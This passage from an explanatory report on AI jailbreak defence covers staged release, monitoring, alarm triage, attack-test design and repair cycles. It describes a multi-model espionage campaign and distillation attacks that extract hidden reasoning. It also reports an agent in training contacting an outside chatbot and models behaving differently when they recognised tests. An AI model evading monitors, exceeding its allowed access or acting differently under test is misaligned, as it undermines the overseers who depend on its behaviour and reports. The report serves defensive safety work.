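| Claude Fable 5 (research finding) | In the flaws Fable found while repairing code | Anthropic and the person asking | Refusal training, which stopped the review but not the repair | Huge numbers of ordinary requests to repair code |

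### Laboratory findings and documented harm

Only the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, which broke into a handful of organisations, is known to have harmed anyone outside a test. The other seven cases are experiments, competitions and, for Fable, a research report.

Experiments can exaggerate the danger because a grader may accept wrong answers, simulated tools hold no real patients' records, and nobody bans the attacker. They can also understate it, because a laboratory attacker stops when the budget runs out and doesn't use stolen keys. A defender who ranked threats by their success rates in published tests could easily have overlooked GTG-1002's combination of a cover story, divided work and ordinary security tools.

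The lack of documented harm from the other methods is only weak evidence that they have caused none, because people can document only what someone was able to see. GTG-1002 left traces in Anthropic's records and on its victims' networks. But when an attacker splits a task between two companies' models and an open-weight model, only the attacker sees the combined answer, so such attacks could be fairly common without any being reported.

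Distillation, which Fable's classifiers also cover, is another kind of misuse that can involve many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated conversations to extract the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI found activity from as early as the first week of July 2026 and announced the disruption on 30 September. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models. Staff who review such accounts one at a time might see many small violations and miss a coordinated campaign.

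### Planning for each stage of release

The number of attackers can rise sharply when a developer opens a model to a new group, so a defence plan should change with each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, then more on the model's own training and on system controls as access widens. Some of this is common practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that recur in developers' policies, including testing during training and before and after deployment, and conditions for halting development.

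OpenAI's last stage covers everything from a small group of customers to the whole public. The table below divides release into finer stages and uses budgets from real tests where possible.

| Stage | Attackers expected | Budget to plan for | Functions exposed | Observation scope needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | In-house testers, and anyone with a stolen staff login | Hundreds of turns per task, with restarts | Company code, files and messages | Every tool call and all of an employee's sessions |
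| Trusted testers | Invited specialists | About 100 people for several months | Most of the planned product | All of a tester's sessions |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders working for prizes | Several thousand hours | The system named in the rules | All of a participant's sessions |
| Public app and programming interface | Anyone, including criminals and states | Millions of attempts, some with stolen keys | Web access, code execution and customers' own tools | Linked sessions and accounts, and the results of tool calls |
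| Downloadable weights | Anyone | No limit | The whole model | None available to the developer |

Even a large group of invited testers is a small sample of the attackers a popular product will face. According to OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. Gray Swan's challenge in November 2026 attracted about 45 times as many people.

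Li and colleagues reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and classified 34 as detectable within one session. The other 11 have some part that a monitor could detect only by linking sessions. A session-level monitor is therefore a sensible minimum at every stage where the developer can monitor at all. But these counts give only a rough idea of how much each observation scope covers, because they are shares of published methods, not of attacks, and an attacker can easily open a second account.

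The next table proposes tests, monitors and conditions based on these expectations. Each company would have to set its own numerical limits.

| Before opening the model to | Test | Monitor | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Automated attackers with the tools that staff will use | A record of every tool call, with an automatic stop | Staff have practised stopping the model |
| Trusted testers | Multi-turn and tool attacks on the complete product | Session-level monitoring | The success rate in the worst group of attacks is below the limit |
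| Bounty participants | Invited specialists who choose their own methods | Review of each participant's sessions together | No serious finding remains unrepaired |
| The public | Long, open-ended attacks for prizes | Linking across accounts, with a second check on alarms | The monitors catch planted attacks, and staff can handle the false alarms |
| People who download the weights | Attacks on a copy without refusal training | None after release | The risk is acceptable with every removable safeguard gone |

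Internal use needs its own plan because employees often give a model more access than customers do. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's post, reports that models that staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It applies the same cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers to employees' use that it plans to apply to the public's, which also lets it find some false positives before customers do.

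Defenders need to practise stopping a model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. Nobody had jailbroken the agent, but the delay would matter just as much in an attack. An agent that made one request per second would make 9,000 in that time. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't include the time someone takes to decide to give the order. A drill should therefore time the whole response, from the first suspicious action to the last action the model completes.

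A developer can also widen access one function at a time. It might release a chatbot to everyone but reserve code execution for verified customers until it has tested the two together. OpenAI restricts some of its most capable services for cybersecurity and the life sciences to vetted professionals and researchers.

Conditions work best when the company sets them before it sees the test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A company under pressure to launch may interpret that wording generously. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase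 the risk of severe harm. But in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting these rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Approval should also expire if conditions change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. For a jailbreak defence, those changes might include a new tool, a competitor's model that combines well with the product, or a jump in traffic. The framework also treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

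Outside evaluators can check whether a company follows its plan. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in late 2026 and promised access to internal resources that can include monitoring systems. Most of the first projects concern models that misbehave on their own, so they don't replace testing by people who attack the safeguards as criminals would.

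### How many alarms staff can handle

A monitor that performs well in tests can still overwhelm the people who read its alarms. Suppose a public service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 90% of the malicious conversations and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check reviews everything the monitor flagged, keeping 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

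| | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Daily traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 86 | About 100 |

After the first step, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the company needs about 315 people working eight-hour days. After the second step, nearly half the alarms are real and six people can handle them.

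The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. Otherwise, error rates measured for the second check on ordinary traffic may not hold for the conversations the first check flags. A nurse's question about a lethal dose, for example, may trigger both checks for the same reason. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and the company would need 65 people. Developers should therefore measure the second check on conversations the first has flagged, and prefer a pair of checks that make different mistakes, as Anthropic's probe and classifier tend to do.

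The same monitor's alarms are much more reliable where attacks are more common. Suppose ten of a restricted programme's 10,000 daily conversations are malicious. The first check alone would produce nine true alarms and about ten false ones. A company might therefore not need a second check until public launch, and a successful trial with invited users wouldn't show whether the monitor was ready for the public.

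A small error rate also adds up for each user. Someone who has five conversations a day will have 1,825 in a year. If errors fell evenly, that person would have an 84% chance of being flagged at least once by the first monitor, but only about a 1.8% chance after both checks. A company that suspended accounts on the first monitor's alarm alone would eventually suspend most of its regular users. In practice, chemists and security staff would get far more than their share of the errors.

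About 14 malicious conversations a day still get past the two checks, or more than 5,000 a year. Linking conversations can help find some of the attackers behind them. Suppose an attacker needs 20 conversations, and each has only a 10% chance of being caught because it looks harmless. If the catches are independent, the checks have an 88% chance of catching at least one. Investigators can then examine the other 19, provided they can link them to the same person.

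### Choosing tests from a space too large to cover

An agent with ten tools can make a million different sequences of six tool calls, before counting differences in wording, conversation length or the number of agents. No company can test every combination. A random sample would be misleading, because attackers concentrate on whatever works.

A better approach is to divide the attacks into groups by strategy and setting. Single-turn attacks and the four multi-turn categories from Li and colleagues make five strategies. A company could try each one with no tools, with tools that read outside material and with tools that change other systems, first on one agent and then on several. That makes 30 groups, or 9,000 attempts at 300 per group. If all 300 independent attempts in a group failed, the rule of three would put the success rate for attacks like those below about 1%.

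The company should set the budget for an attempt before testing starts. It might allow 20 messages, including any restarts, and give every automated attacker the same planning resources. It could then run a second round with a larger budget.

An average over the groups can hide a serious weakness. If 29 groups have a success rate of 1% and one has 40%, the average is only 2.3%, but an attacker who finds the weak group will keep using it. The company should therefore base its decision to release the model on the worst group's rate.

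Other companies' results are a poor guide to which group that will be. Conley and Chang tested five conversational strategies on 15 closed models. Average success rates ranged only from 20% for Crescendo to 30% for role-play, but for each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. They recommend publishing results by strategy for every new release.

Results from small groups are uncertain, however. When they sorted their multi-turn attacks by subject, most combinations of model and subject had only five attacks. Five failed attacks in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%. The worst group may also rank worst by chance. If all 30 groups had a true success rate of 5% and a company made only 100 attempts in each, there would be a 58% chance that at least one group showed a rate of 10% or more. Testers should run new attacks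 on the worst groups before deciding how serious the problem is.

Conley and Chang also suggest holding a release for review if the attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points in any of six weak areas (three prompt techniques and three kinds of content). They chose this limit to exceed the margin of error for a whole model tested on 2,006 prompts. A single area would have far fewer prompts, so its margin of error would be larger. If each area had 100 new prompts per release and a 30% success rate, chance alone would trigger a review for almost nine in ten releases, assuming the areas were independent. Reusing the same prompts would reduce the noise, but developers might then fix the model only against those prompts. A company could keep one fixed set of prompts for comparing releases and a fresh set for finding new problems.

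Testers should keep some attacks from developers until the final test. They can withhold a whole strategy from training, test the classifier on it, and repeat this with each of the other strategies. Withholding only individual prompts isn't enough, because the classifier may have learned the strategy from similar ones. Withholding a strategy comes closer to testing the classifier on a newly invented attack, though even a withheld strategy is already known to somebody. Once developers have used the withheld attacks to make fixes, they need new ones for the next test.

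Where even 30 groups would be too few, testers can use a method from software engineering that covers every pair of options from different settings. Five settings with four options each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every such pair. These tests would catch a weakness that needs two particular conditions but might miss one that needs three. GTG-1002's campaign combined three methods, so testers should also build some cases from real incidents.

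Testers should attack the finished product, with its filters, tools and customer-facing settings, because tests of a bare model or a single classifier miss faults in how the parts work together. They should repeat the most important attacks whenever a customer connects a powerful new tool.

Even a test of the complete product can give the wrong failure rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that tended to reason about what a test was looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they would misbehave. The study looked at models that break rules on their own, so its findings may not apply to jailbreaks. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation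 of real use and AI agents that search for failures, because it can't test a model in every possible situation.

### From a report to a repair

After release, testing becomes a cycle. Someone reports a jailbreak, and the developer reproduces it, rates its severity, repairs the safeguard, tests the repair and measures how many more harmless requests the product now blocks.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as sources of reports, along with activity outside OpenAI's own services. Developers also need to make reporting safe. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), anyone who circumvents its safeguards may lose access, which could discourage a researcher who found a jailbreak outside an official bounty from reporting it. Clear rules for testing in good faith would give that researcher a reason to come forward.

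Reproducing a jailbreak may take many tries, because a model doesn't always answer the same way. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time, a developer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only failures. Fourteen independent tries reduce that chance to about 4%. Staff should also use the reporter's exact settings, including the connected tools, before they dismiss the finding.

The severity rating then determines how quickly the developer must act. If a jailbreak is serious, the developer may have to switch off one function or withdraw the model while engineers work on a lasting fix. The first fix can be a narrow filter trained on imitations of the reported attack, as in the rapid response experiments. Engineers still need to look for the underlying cause, or the same weakness may reappear in a different form.

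The retest should include attackers that adapt to the repair. OpenAI did this when it made its models' hidden reasoning harder to extract. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. OKDIARIO reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% when the attackers sought the reasoning behind the current request. The improvement is large, but the model changed along with its safeguards, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. Testing the new model with the old safeguards would show how much the new ones contributed.

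The false positives that a repair adds are easy to miss. If a repair raises the share of harmless conversations blocked from 0.10% to 0.11%, a service with 10 million conversations a day will block about 1,000 more each day. A test on 5,000 harmless conversations would show only half an extra error on average, too little to reveal the increase. Detecting it reliably would take more than a million conversations before the repair and as many afterwards. A public service has enough traffic for this, but it would first have to run the new filter without blocking anything and record what it would have blocked. Twelve such repairs would more than double the original rate, so developers should track the total and remove old filters that a better classifier has made unnecessary.

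The developer also has to decide what to tell outsiders. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigates any failure of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements. The same group can review decisions about releasing models, so it may have to decide whether to publicise a failure of its own advice.

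Most of this cycle stops working once people have downloaded a model's weights. A researcher can still report a jailbreak, and the developer can reproduce it on the original model and publish a repaired version. But nobody has to install that version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. The developer may also be unable to reproduce a problem that depends on someone's private changes to the model. Companies that run the model for customers can add their own classifiers and updates, so the cycle can continue for their products, but not for copies on criminals' own computers.

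Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, can create the same problem for a closed model. The copy may gain some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the original developer can't patch it. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI tested how much its models' hidden reasoning contributes to this by training two versions of the same student model. One learned from the original model's exact reasoning and the other from what an ordinary user would see. The first usually did better after initial training, but after further training it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow the transfer of hacking skills, but the student also learned a good deal from the visible answers.
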